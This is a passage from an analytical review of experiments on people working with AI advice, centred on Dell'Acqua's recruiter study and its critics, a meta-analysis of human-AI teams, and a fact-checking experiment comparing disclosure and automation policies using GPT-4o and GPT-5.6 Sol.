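The gap in time is much larger. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm took about 16 minutes over the 32 scored applications, compared with 10 minutes for those with the 85% algorithm and 11 for those with no AI. The extra time shrank as they worked, however. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent 12.5 seconds longer than those without AI on each of the first 16 scored applications, and 7.8 seconds longer on each of the last 16. Since the job lasted about an hour, the experiment can't show whether any of this extra care would last through a week of screening.

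Dell'Acqua also reports in the abstract that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, and the HBS AI Institute repeats this claim in its summary for managers. The results for each half of the task don't support it. From the first half of the scored applications to the second, the share of right decisions rose by about 2.7 percentage points with the 75% algorithm, 3.5 with the 85% algorithm and 2.9 with no AI. If recruiters did learn something specific to the weaker algorithm, they probably did so during the eight practice cases, which these figures leave out.

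### Differences by experience

Dell'Acqua emphasizes a comparison between more and less experienced recruiters. He counted recruiters as experienced in HR if they agreed that they had "considerable experience" in the field, and as experienced with AI if they agreed that they had worked with AI advice in recruiting before. The table shows how many percentage points each AI added to the share of right decisions, compared with similar recruiters without AI.

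| | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More HR experience (113 recruiters) | +3.1 | +1.0 | +10.9 |
| Less HR experience (49) | +0.4 | +2.5 | +16.8 |
| More AI experience (47) | +4.6 | +0.6 | +7.9 |
| Less AI experience (115) | +1.9 | +2.3 | +14.3 |

Only recruiters with more experience, whether in HR or with AI, made better decisions with the weaker algorithm than with the 85% one. Those with less experience were right slightly more often with the 85% algorithm.

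Experienced recruiters also gained less from perfect advice, which suggests that they were more inclined to trust their own judgement. Because this advice was always right, every wrong decision by a recruiter who received it was an override. Recruiters who had used AI advice before overrode it about 19% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. Recruiters with this prior experience also worked longest with the weaker algorithm, spending 16 seconds more per application than similar recruiters without AI. The increase was only 7 seconds among recruiters new to AI advice.

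Dell'Acqua concludes that the habit of thinking independently helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. This is plausible and would explain why the weaker algorithm helped some people and not others. But the 49 recruiters with less HR experience were split between four arms, with only about a dozen in each, so a few unusually good or bad recruiters could produce differences of this size. Recruiters also rated their own experience after finishing the task, which may have influenced their answers.

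### Did following the advice lower accuracy?

Recruiters who often follow advice may be less skilled or less diligent than those who don't, so comparing the two wouldn't show whether following it made their decisions worse. To address this, Dell'Acqua used the random assignment of recruiters to the 85% or the 75% algorithm as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation that changes the behaviour a researcher wants to study. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm followed its advice about 21 percentage points more often than those with the 75% algorithm. Dividing the difference in accuracy between these groups by the difference in how often they followed the advice gives the estimated effect of following it.

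Switching from never following the advice to always following it would lower a recruiter's ten-point score by an estimated 1.08 points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. It would lower the share of right decisions by an estimated 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Dell'Acqua takes these estimates as evidence that recruiters with the better algorithm did worse because they followed it more.

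This method requires that the choice of algorithm affect accuracy only by changing how often recruiters follow the advice, but here it could have affected accuracy in other ways. The 85% algorithm's advice was right more often, which should have raised accuracy by itself. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm also spent longer on each application, which could have made them better at judging how confident to be even when they agreed with the AI. The estimate is therefore mostly the original gap between the two groups on a different scale, and it adds little independent evidence about what caused that gap.

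In a similar calculation for all the groups, following AI advice raised the share of correct decisions by 10.2 percentage points. The calculation includes the perfect advice, which recruiters could only benefit from following.

### Dell'Acqua's interpretation

The strongest evidence for Dell'Acqua's account comes from comparing the 85% algorithm with the perfect advice. Recruiters with perfect advice had nothing to gain from looking closely at an application, while those with the 85% algorithm knew from their instructions to expect about 15 errors in every hundred applications. Yet both groups spent 18.8 seconds on each application. Recruiters who read that their AI was wrong a quarter of the time spent over 60% longer than either group and made slightly better decisions than those with the 85% algorithm.

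Several features of the experiment make this account more persuasive. The participants were professionals doing their normal kind of work, and they earned more if they were accurate. The AI was assigned at random, so the result can't be due to firms with lazier staff buying better AI. Recruiters also knew roughly how accurate their algorithm was, so a wildly exaggerated idea of its abilities is unlikely to explain the result. The differences by experience also fit this account, since recruiters with useful judgement of their own lose more by not using it.

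On this reading, AI quality and human effort are substitutes, and a firm that chooses its AI by testing it without people may choose the wrong one. Dell'Acqua writes that getting the most from people and AI together "may require lower quality AI", depending on the people's effort, learning and skills. He also suggests that such responses could help explain why rapid progress in AI has shown up so little in productivity statistics.

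This account fits the recruiters without AI less well, because they had every reason to look closely but took hardly any longer than those with the 85% algorithm. Perhaps an application with so little in it takes about 20 seconds to read. If so, recruiters with the 85% algorithm may have been working at a normal pace rather than paying too little attention, and we need to explain why the 75% algorithm made people slow down.

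Dell'Acqua proposes that firms use "custom AI" that keeps people engaged where their attention is useful, rather than simply buy worse AI. He suggests that stronger incentives or more interesting tasks might have the same effect. The HBS AI Institute adds more specific ideas, such as flagging borderline cases as uncertain or asking people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. The experiment tested none of these ideas. Its only way of making recruiters more careful was to give them a less accurate algorithm and tell them it was less accurate.

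### Retellings and publication

Some popular accounts go further than the results do. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm got 2.1 percentage points more decisions right than those with no AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, claims instead that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), an interview on Dropbox's blog, Dell'Acqua himself described falling asleep at the wheel as performance going down because people copy and paste an AI's answers without checking. That describes a common worry about chatbots well, but his recruiters had nothing to copy and paste, and those with the better algorithm did worse only than those with a weaker one.

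The study still seems to be a working paper in late 2026, more than four years after it appeared. Two 2026 articles in *Organization Science* that Dell'Acqua co-wrote, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* and *The Cybernetic Teammate*, cite it as a working paper, and the *Management Science* article *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* does too. Dell'Acqua's doctoral thesis at Columbia University, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), includes a chapter on the same subject, so his examiners probably read some version of the study. But there is no sign that the study has passed a journal's peer review.

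Outsiders have also had trouble checking the plan Dell'Acqua registered in advance. The 2022 paper describes the registration as under embargo, and Collins still couldn't consult it in December 2024. Readers therefore have to take his word that he planned to give the two accuracy measures equal standing. This matters because the weaker algorithm's advantage is much clearer on the measure that includes confidence.

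## How much the recruiter result can support

Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment clearly spent much longer on each application when they had the weaker algorithm. The evidence that the extra time caught more errors or produced better decisions is weaker, although the HBS AI Institute's summary calls the results "clear and striking".

### Did the extra time help?

The 75% algorithm clearly slowed recruiters down. They spent ten seconds more per application than recruiters with no AI, give or take five or six seconds. For the 85% algorithm, the estimates range from about five seconds less than with no AI to two seconds more. Recruiters with this algorithm may have cut their effort by up to a quarter, or not at all, so the estimates don't show that the better algorithm sped them up.

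The click data give little support to the idea that slower recruiters looked for more information. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm made about half a click more per application than those with the 85% one. That gap shrinks to 0.15 clicks once Dell'Acqua adjusts for the recruiters' experience and how they did at the start, so most of it probably reflects differences between the two groups of recruiters.

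Accuracy also did not follow time closely. Between the first and second halves of the scored applications, the extra time recruiters spent with the 75% algorithm fell by more than a third, but their accuracy advantage over recruiters without AI only went from 3.3 percentage points to 3.1. Practice may have made up for the shorter time, but recruiters with the 75% algorithm improved no more than the others did.

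Dell'Acqua's experiment changed recruiters' effort and their advice at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of effort. That would require making some recruiters work harder while leaving their advice the same. The same problem undermines his instrumental-variable estimate, which suggests that following the advice lowers the share of right decisions by about four percentage points. A recruiter who always followed the 85% algorithm would be right 85% of the time, and one who always did the opposite would be right 15% of the time, so following it must raise accuracy by a lot.

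### Which errors did recruiters catch?

The puzzling detection rates of about 95% for the weaker algorithm and 52% for the better one follow from Dell'Acqua's published averages. A decision is right if the recruiter follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. Let *R* be the share of all applications on which she follows correct advice, and *W* the share on which she follows wrong advice. As before, *A* is the AI's stand-alone accuracy. Then

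share of advice followed = *R* + *W*

joint accuracy = *R* + (1 − *A* − *W*).

Rearranging the second equation gives *R* − *W* = joint accuracy − (1 − *A*). Combining this with the known sum, *R* + *W*, gives both values. The table shows the results per 100 applications.

| | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 51.8 | 66.6 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 23.6 | 7.8 |
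| Followed wrong advice | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Rejected correct advice | 23.2 | 18.4 |

The second and third rows give the two detection rates. If the 95% is correct, recruiters with the weaker algorithm were right on 95% of the applications it got wrong and on only 69% of those it got right. The applications the algorithm got wrong would have to be the ones recruiters found easiest to judge.

Oddly, the figures also imply that a better algorithm makes decisions worse even if nobody relaxes, because people reject wrong recommendations more reliably than they accept correct ones, and a better algorithm gives them fewer wrong ones. Suppose recruiters with the 85% algorithm had treated its advice as the other group treated theirs, rejecting 95% of wrong recommendations and 31% of correct ones. They would have been right 72.8% of the time, less often than the 74.4% they actually achieved, so on these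 figures relaxing would have helped.

Small inaccuracies in the published averages can't explain this. If recruiters had followed the weaker algorithm 56% of the time instead of 53%, they would still have caught 89% of its errors. If the algorithm was right on only 70% of the scored applications, they would have caught 87%. The 53% figure is close to the arithmetic minimum, because recruiters who are right 75.4% of the time must agree with a 75%-accurate algorithm on at least 50.4% of applications.

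The paper probably counts a recruiter as following the advice whenever she agrees with it. In the group with perfect advice, agreeing with the advice is the same as being right, and the two published figures for that group are almost identical (84.9% and 84.8%). If the paper required something more than agreement, it would have to apply that stricter definition to the weaker algorithm but not to the perfect one.

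The weaker algorithm's mistakes may also have been easy to spot. Dell'Acqua's closing questionnaire mentions "scores produced by AI", so recruiters may have seen more than a yes or a no. If so, they could have doubted advice with a score near the cut-off. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions if its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more reliably. Its experiment therefore includes an assistant that is right only 55% of the time but almost always states lower confidence when it is wrong, alongside four assistants that are right 66% of the time. If the scores from Dell'Acqua's weaker algorithm were a better guide to its mistakes, its advantage might have had little to do with how often it was wrong.

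But a doubtful score is only a reason for a recruiter to look again. After a second look, she would still agree with the algorithm fairly often, including on some of the applications it got wrong. To match the published figures, she would have to disagree with it on nearly all of those.

That leaves the possibility of a mistake in the data. The weaker algorithm combined two programs, and if the analysis compared recruiters' decisions with something other than the advice they saw, the share of advice followed would come out too low. This is a guess, but anyone with the original data could check it quickly. Until someone does, the 95% shouldn't count as evidence that a less accurate AI keeps people alert.

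Recruiters with the 85%-accurate algorithm got 25.6 of every 100 decisions wrong, while the algorithm itself got only 15 wrong. Even if they had repeated all 15 of its errors, at least 10.6 of their mistakes must have come from rejecting correct advice, whatever share of the advice they followed. The published shares imply that 18.4 did, or about seven in ten of this group's mistakes.

### Did the weaker algorithm produce better decisions?

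Recruiters with the better algorithm were right one percentage point less often than those in the other group, with a p-value of 0.52. If the algorithms were equally good for decisions, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The margin of error is about three points either way, so the data are consistent with the better algorithm making decisions anywhere from four points worse to two points better.

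The ten-point score, which includes confidence, gives a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after adjustment for experience and early accuracy. Collins describes this as "scraping under" the usual threshold. He also understood the registered plan to emphasise the confidence measure over the interview decision. Dell'Acqua's paper says he registered both. If so, that is a fair reply to the suspicion that he chose the headline measure after seeing which result was significant.

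Registering two measures does raise the chance of a false positive, though. The strictest correction would double the p-value to 0.10 or 0.12. That is too harsh here, because the measures overlap heavily, but a result this close to the threshold can't withstand much correction.

The experiment supports much more firmly a different finding, that most of the better algorithm's extra accuracy did not carry over into recruiters' decisions. Dell'Acqua gave one group an algorithm that was ten percentage points more accurate, but their decisions improved by at most about two points. This matters to a firm about to pay for a more accurate screening tool, even if the weaker tool isn't better.

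The lack of improvement could be due to recruiters making less effort or giving good advice too little weight. The count of wrong decisions mainly supports the second explanation, because even the smallest possible number of wrongly rejected recommendations is enough to explain the whole gap between the recruiters and their algorithm.

### Collins's critique

The 85% algorithm would have got 85% of decisions right if the firm had used its output directly, but recruiters making the final decision with its help got about 74% right. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm were right about as often as the algorithm alone. Collins argues from the gap in the first case that recruiters should have relied on the algorithm more, and that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

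He couldn't tell whether the algorithm would also do better on the ten-point score, because he didn't know if its recommendations came with a confidence rating. But a recruiter could have supplied the rating herself. If she had accepted every recommendation from the 85% algorithm and always ticked "very confident", she would have earned 9 points for each right decision and 2 for each wrong one, an average of 7.95. The recruiters in the experiment averaged 7.16 with that algorithm, 7.37 with the weaker one and, even with perfect advice, only 7.84.

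It is unclear why professionals with a bonus at stake rejected so much good advice. They may have overrated their own judgement. They were also freelancers, and the advertisement mentioned the possibility of more work, so some may have worried that they would look unnecessary if they only copied an algorithm. People do reject advice they know to be good. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants replaced recommendations they knew were 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

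One reply to Collins is that many firms can't remove the recruiter. The law may require a person to decide, or the firm may not trust the algorithm to reflect what it values. Applicants also prefer that a human decide. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between descriptions of hiring processes. A process was 29 percentage points more likely to be chosen if a human decided with suggestions from an AI than if the AI decided alone. A firm that automated its screening to gain ten points of accuracy might therefore lose some of the applicants it wanted.

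Dell'Acqua gives another reason, that applicants can game an algorithm. Websites already let them run a CV through screening software before they apply, and a human reader may notice when a CV has been written to please a machine. He built the applications in his experiment from survey data, so none had been written that way and recruiters had no chance to show this skill. They also saw only a few facts about each person and had to ignore everything except maths ability. Recruiters who can interview people, or who know the team that is hiring, may have much more to add. Collins's advice is sound when people know nothing that the algorithm doesn't, but this is seldom true of ordinary hiring decisions.

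If a firm must keep its recruiters, the right comparison is between recruiters using one algorithm and recruiters using the other. Those groups differed by one point, which may be due to chance.

### Accuracy or adjectives?

Collins also noticed that the two groups read different descriptions of their algorithms, and that more than the number had changed.

| Part of the instructions | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm |
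|---|---|---|
| How it had performed | "well" | "very well" |
| How the firm felt about its choices | "pleased" | "very pleased" |
| Mistakes on close calls | "some" | "a few" |
| Correct recommendations | "large majority" (about 75%) | "vast majority" (about 85%) |

Any of these changes could have made recruiters more careful. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect, because people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range, but that some of the wording may have mattered. The result from the group with perfect advice weakly supports him. Those recruiters were told that their algorithm was more than 99% accurate, yet they spent no less time per application than recruiters who were told about 85%. But 20 seconds may already have been close to the least time the task allowed, in which case no description could have made them faster.

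The difference affects what a firm should do. If a lukewarm description is what makes people careful, the firm can buy the best algorithm and describe it without enthusiasm. Collins proposes testing this by giving recruiters the better algorithm with the weaker one's description, changing only the percentage. A firm could use such a description honestly, since it doesn't have to say it is "very pleased" with its software.

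The wording doesn't invalidate the result on time. Each recruiter read only about her own algorithm, and those whose instructions described a less reliable one worked more slowly. But because of the wording, the experiment tested several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much recruiters' effort would fall if a firm improved its algorithm from 75% to 85% without telling them.

### People and AI in other experiments

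The pattern Collins describes, in which people improve with a good algorithm but don't match it, is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

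People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, people or the AI, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was stronger. People with AI beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better.

Two tasks from the same set of experiments show the difference. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In a bird identification task, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

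This pattern can explain the results for Dell'Acqua's recruiters without assuming they were lazy. They lost no accuracy by overriding the 75% algorithm, which was about as good as they were, but lost a lot by overriding the 85% algorithm, which was much better. They also did unusually badly with the 85% algorithm, closing only about 2 of the nearly 13 points between their own accuracy and the algorithm's, while the hotel reviewers closed 14 of 18.

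This does not show that better AI leads to worse decisions. The gap between the team and the AI widens when the AI is stronger partly because there is more to lose by overriding it. The team's gain over people working alone was larger when the AI was stronger than the person, at 0.74 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared experiments with different tasks and participants, so they can't show what happens to the same people when their AI improves.

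The losses may not be permanent, either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Newer evidence still shows a loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, which the earlier review had hardly covered. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

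That second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks covered just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies and have similar results. Both include only peer-reviewed work, which excludes Dell'Acqua's working paper, so they agree with his results without drawing on them.

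Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such experiments make people look worse than they need to. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review had told participants, in at least some conditions, whether their answers were right. People and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone when people got this feedback (by 0.12), and slightly worse when they didn't (by 0.17). The difference is tentative, and none of the studies varied feedback at random.

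Dell'Acqua's recruiters got feedback on only eight applications they reviewed with the AI. With more feedback, they might have learned how much overriding the AI was hurting their results. Real recruiters rarely get even that much, so participants had a better chance to learn this in the experiment than they would on the job.

### Replication

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, because the change in treatment was small and the p-value was close to the significance threshold. He is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The data support his optimism about time, but the gap in clicks between the two algorithms could easily be due to chance.

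A replication would have to be large to settle whether the two groups that matter differ in how often they make the right decision. Those groups had 81 recruiters in total after exclusions. If the true difference is one percentage point, an experiment of that size would detect it about one time in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 1,500 recruiters. At the average rate that Dell'Acqua paid, hiring each of them for an hour would cost about $60,000 in total before bonuses.

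## The fact-checking experiment: effort by level of AI confidence

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues ran a fact-checking experiment in two stages, with 1,501 American adults in the first and another 2,000 in the second. This is about the size that a replication of Dell'Acqua's experiment would need to be. Participants saw the AI's confidence level for each case. Like Dell'Acqua, Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI seemed more likely to be right. But they also found that showing people less of the AI's information would not have improved decisions.

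### The task

Participants judged statements from FEVEROUS, a public database whose contributors wrote claims based on Wikipedia and labelled each one according to the evidence. About 65% of the statements were true.

The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers asked it "True or False" about each statement and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the two words. They then grouped statements with similar scores and replaced each score with the share of statements in the group that were true. The resulting assessments are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 70% are true.

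Participants used a slider to estimate the probability that each statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as a verdict of "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, plus a chance to win $20 that grew with the accuracy of their estimates. They saw the right answer after every statement, so they had many more opportunities than Dell'Acqua's recruiters to learn when to trust the AI.

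In stage 1, each participant judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's assessment. People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it rated at 50%. Clicks on the Google search link and reported use of outside sources followed a similar pattern.

### When hiding information can help

To find out whether the lost effort did any harm, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the probability that a person's verdict is right after the AI tells her that a statement has probability *x* of being true. If *V*(0.5) is 0.62, for example, people get 62% of statements right when the AI says each has a 50% chance of being true. The curve reflects everything that affects the verdict, including what people know, how hard they look and how badly they misjudge the AI.

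The natural comparison is with letting the AI decide, by taking whichever answer it rates as likelier.

The shape of *V* also shows whether people would be more accurate if the AI hid some information by giving different cases the same description. Suppose that two thirds of a batch of statements have a 57% chance of being true and the rest have an 81% chance. The AI could report each statement's own probability or report the average, 65%, for all of them. According to the stage 1 estimates, people are right 64% of the time when they see 57% and 79% of the time when they see 81%, which averages to 69%. When they see 65%, they are right only about 67% of the time. Reporting the average would therefore lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

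Blurring never helps if *V* is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. The line shows the average accuracy from reporting two assessments separately, and the curve beneath it shows the accuracy from reporting their average.

Effort crowd-out can make the curve *V* non-convex. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter checks only candidates with a 20% to 80% chance of being good, and is always right when she checks. If the AI rates one candidate at 70% and another at 88%, she checks the first and accepts the second unchecked, so she is right 94% of the time on average. If the AI instead gives both candidates their average rating of 79%, she checks both and makes no mistakes. Her *V* is 100% for ratings from 20% to 80%, then drops to 80% just above that range, so withholding information can improve her accuracy by keeping ratings in the range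 where she checks.

The fact-checkers' curve had no such drop. It was approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). The test could have missed a small departure from convexity, but one large enough to make hiding information worthwhile should have been visible with 45,000 judgements. So for statements that people decide, the best policy was to show them the AI's exact assessment.

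This result assumes that only the stated probability matters, so an assessment of 65% must have the same effect whether it describes one kind of statement or combines several. The assumption can fail when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring said that people fail to account for this overlap. The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment, where the correlation between the AI's assessments and those of people working without it was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones.

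Hiding information may still help in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study of radiologists, led by Agarwal, in which withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases.

### Why people did worse than a confident AI

When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI alone. They did worse than the AI on statements it rated below 33% or above 69%.

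As with Dell'Acqua's recruiters, laziness alone can't explain the shortfall, because people who just copied the AI would have matched its performance. Participants must have overridden the AI, and been wrong more often than right when they did. Agarwal and colleagues therefore describe the problem as under-response.

This can happen either because people underestimate the AI's reliability or because they overestimate the reliability of their own evidence. Participants' slider ratings suggest that overconfidence was common. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. The overconfidence was especially strong among people who didn't use outside sources.

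To measure the two errors, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how strongly people's final judgements responded to each source of information. A simple version of their model is

log odds of the final judgement = *b* × log odds from the AI + *c* × log odds from the person's own evidence.

If the two sources are independent and we ignore the share of statements that are true overall, the ideal weights are *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of about 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of about 1.6.

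Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1 in favour), while a person's own search suggests odds of 3 to 1 against. She would put the chance at 57% with the ideal weights, but with the estimated weights she puts it at 34% and wrongly sides with her own search.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing people's overconfidence alone would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they give the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Ideal reasoning would add 2.2 points in total. The radiologists showed the reverse pattern, giving a weight of 0.87 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may be more open to advice but overrate themselves. Two studies of very different tasks can't establish this, and the researchers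 had not planned the analysis of the fact-checkers' weights.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether exaggerating the AI's confidence would make up for people's under-response to it. In their scenario, the AI reports 100% for every statement it rated at 75% or more, and 0% for every statement it rated at 32% or less. People's accuracy would rise from 73.5% with honest assessments to 74.7% if they took these reports at face value, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned what the reports really meant.

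### Five ways to divide the work

Stage 2 of *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* tested whether the curve could predict the results of untried policies. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) registered the plan for this test before it began. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order.

Two of the policies use selective automation, in which the AI decides the statements it is confident about and people decide the rest. Under the other three, people decide every statement. The table compares the accuracy predicted from stage 1 with the accuracy achieved in stage 2. Human time is the average over all statements, counting zero for those the AI decides.

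| Policy | What the AI decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, full disclosure | Ratings below 33% or above 69% | The exact assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 s |
| Automation, no disclosure | Ratings below 40% or above 67% | 57% for every statement | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
| Full disclosure | Nothing | The exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
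| Stoplight | Nothing | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 s |
| No disclosure | Nothing | 65% for every statement | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 s |

The 57% and 65% are the shares of true statements among those that people had to judge, so participants could not learn anything about a particular statement from them. The stoplight policy divided the AI's assessments into low, middle and high groups, like red, yellow and green lights, and showed participants the average for the statement's group.

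Automation with full disclosure was the best policy, as predicted. It beat full disclosure alone by 2.6 percentage points because it stopped people from overriding the AI where it was confident. It also beat the AI alone, which got 73.3% of statements right, by 1.6 points. People improved accuracy, but only on the statements the AI was unsure about.

Showing people the AI's assessment of those doubtful statements added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An assessment between 33% and 69% is weak evidence of whether a statement is true, so hiding it loses little. There was also little left to gain from combining the AI's assessments with participants' own answers more effectively. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical rule to combine the two as well as possible, and it got 75.3% right.

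The stoplight is the most direct test of whether giving people a less informative AI helps. Participants worked about as long with it as with the exact assessments and were right 0.2 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about one point. If we count only the first policy each person encountered, the difference grows to 2.2 points. That could still be due to chance, but a small benefit from simpler advice remains possible. Any such benefit probably wouldn't come from people working harder, since effort was almost identical under the two policies.

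The predictions were less accurate for the value of AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues expected people to do 6.2 points better with full disclosure than with none, but the gain was only 3.5. Part of the shortfall came from a general drop in performance, since people with full disclosure were less accurate in stage 2 than in stage 1. The rest came from people without useful AI advice doing better than expected, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

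### How much the lost effort cost

If the statements the AI is confident about are easier, people would spend less time on them even without seeing its assessment. The advice may therefore not have caused all of the 40% drop in time in stage 1. Stage 2 gives a better estimate of the advice's effect because it compares people who saw the AI's assessments with people who didn't, on statements of the same kind.

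Seeing the assessments reduced average time by 3.7 seconds, or about 8%. Reported use of outside sources fell by 9% and clicks on the search link by 11%. The effect on time is less certain than the others, because it disappears if we compare only the first policy each person encountered. But that comparison uses a fifth of the data and has a margin of error of about five seconds, so it doesn't rule out a drop of 3.7 seconds.

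Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much this reduced the accuracy of people's own judgement, meaning how often they would have been right based only on what they knew or found out themselves.

| AI's assessment | Change in time | Change in accuracy of own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 s | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 s | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 s | −0.3 points |
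| All statements | −3.7 s | −0.1 points |

People cut their time most on statements the AI rated as probably true, but their judgement of those statements barely got worse. The only loss large enough to distinguish from chance was on statements rated below 25%, and its margin of error was almost as large as the loss itself. The AI rarely gave such low ratings, so the overall effect was close to zero. We would expect this pattern if people spent less time because they skipped checks from which they would have learned nothing new.

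These estimates are indirect, though. The researchers couldn't observe what a person would have thought if she hadn't seen the AI's assessment. They used the policy with no disclosure to measure how accurate people were at each level of effort, then calculated how the lower effort under full disclosure should have affected accuracy. But they didn't randomly assign levels of effort, and people may spend longer on statements they find difficult, which would make extra time look less useful than it is. The method also misses any loss of attention that doesn't show up in time, clicks or reported searches. Agarwal and colleagues call their results "modest evidence" that reduced effort makes people's judgement less precise.

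### Confidence in one case and accuracy overall

The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it was maximally unsure, and recruiters with the 85% accurate algorithm spent about 38% less time than those with the 75% accurate one. The reductions are similar, but the behaviour is different. A fact-checker using the same AI throughout could hurry through a statement rated 98% and slow down for one rated 55%. The recruiters' algorithms differed in average accuracy, and recruiters with the better one may have relaxed on every application, including those where it was likely to be wrong.

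Stage 1 did not vary the AI's average accuracy, so it can't show whether a reputation for accuracy also makes people careless with doubtful cases. The AI's confidence was also an unusually reliable sign of where its mistakes were. If an AI rated 98% of its statements correctly but expressed the same confidence in every rating, users would have no such sign and could save effort only by checking less overall.

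Stage 2 is a little closer to an accuracy experiment. It compares GPT-4o's real assessments, which have a stand-alone accuracy of 73.3%, with uninformative ones that give every statement a 65% chance of being true. The uninformative assessments have a stand-alone accuracy of about 65%, because a user relying on them alone can do no better than call every statement true. Participants put in slightly less effort with the real assessments, but joint accuracy was higher, at 72.3% compared with 68.9%. The rise in accuracy is the opposite of what Dell'Acqua's account predicts for a better AI. But an assessment that is the same for every statement offers almost no advice, so this is closer to a comparison of working with and without AI than of working with a decent AI and a better one.

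### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

Agarwal and colleagues also used *V* to estimate how accurate people would be with a much better AI. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, to assess 5,000 of the statements, and assumed that people would respond to each assessment as the stage 1 participants had responded to the same number from GPT-4o.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything, with full disclosure | Best mix of the two | Share left to people in the best mix |
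|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no internet | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Replacing GPT-4o with Sol and web search raises the AI's stand-alone accuracy by 13.1 points. When people make every decision with the AI's help, their accuracy rises by 8.9 points, even though the better AI is confident more often and people work less on confident cases. Compared with using the AI alone, giving people the final say slightly improves accuracy with GPT-4o but lowers it by 3.4 points with Sol, because people have many more good assessments to override.

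Under the best policy, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but this would improve accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For most of those statements, Sol's confidence is near the edge of the range where people do better, so people are only slightly more accurate than Sol.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a 60% confidence rating from Sol as they treated one from GPT-4o. But people who learned that Sol was an excellent fact-checker might stop looking closely even when it was unsure, which is the danger Dell'Acqua describes. On these figures, such complacency would do little harm, because someone who copied all of Sol's verdicts would be right 86.4% of the time, compared with the 83.0% predicted for people who keep using their own judgement.

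Sol is probably more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers examined 20 statements on which it disagreed with the database and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that share held for all of Sol's apparent errors, it would be wrong on about 5% of statements instead of nearly 14%, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate.

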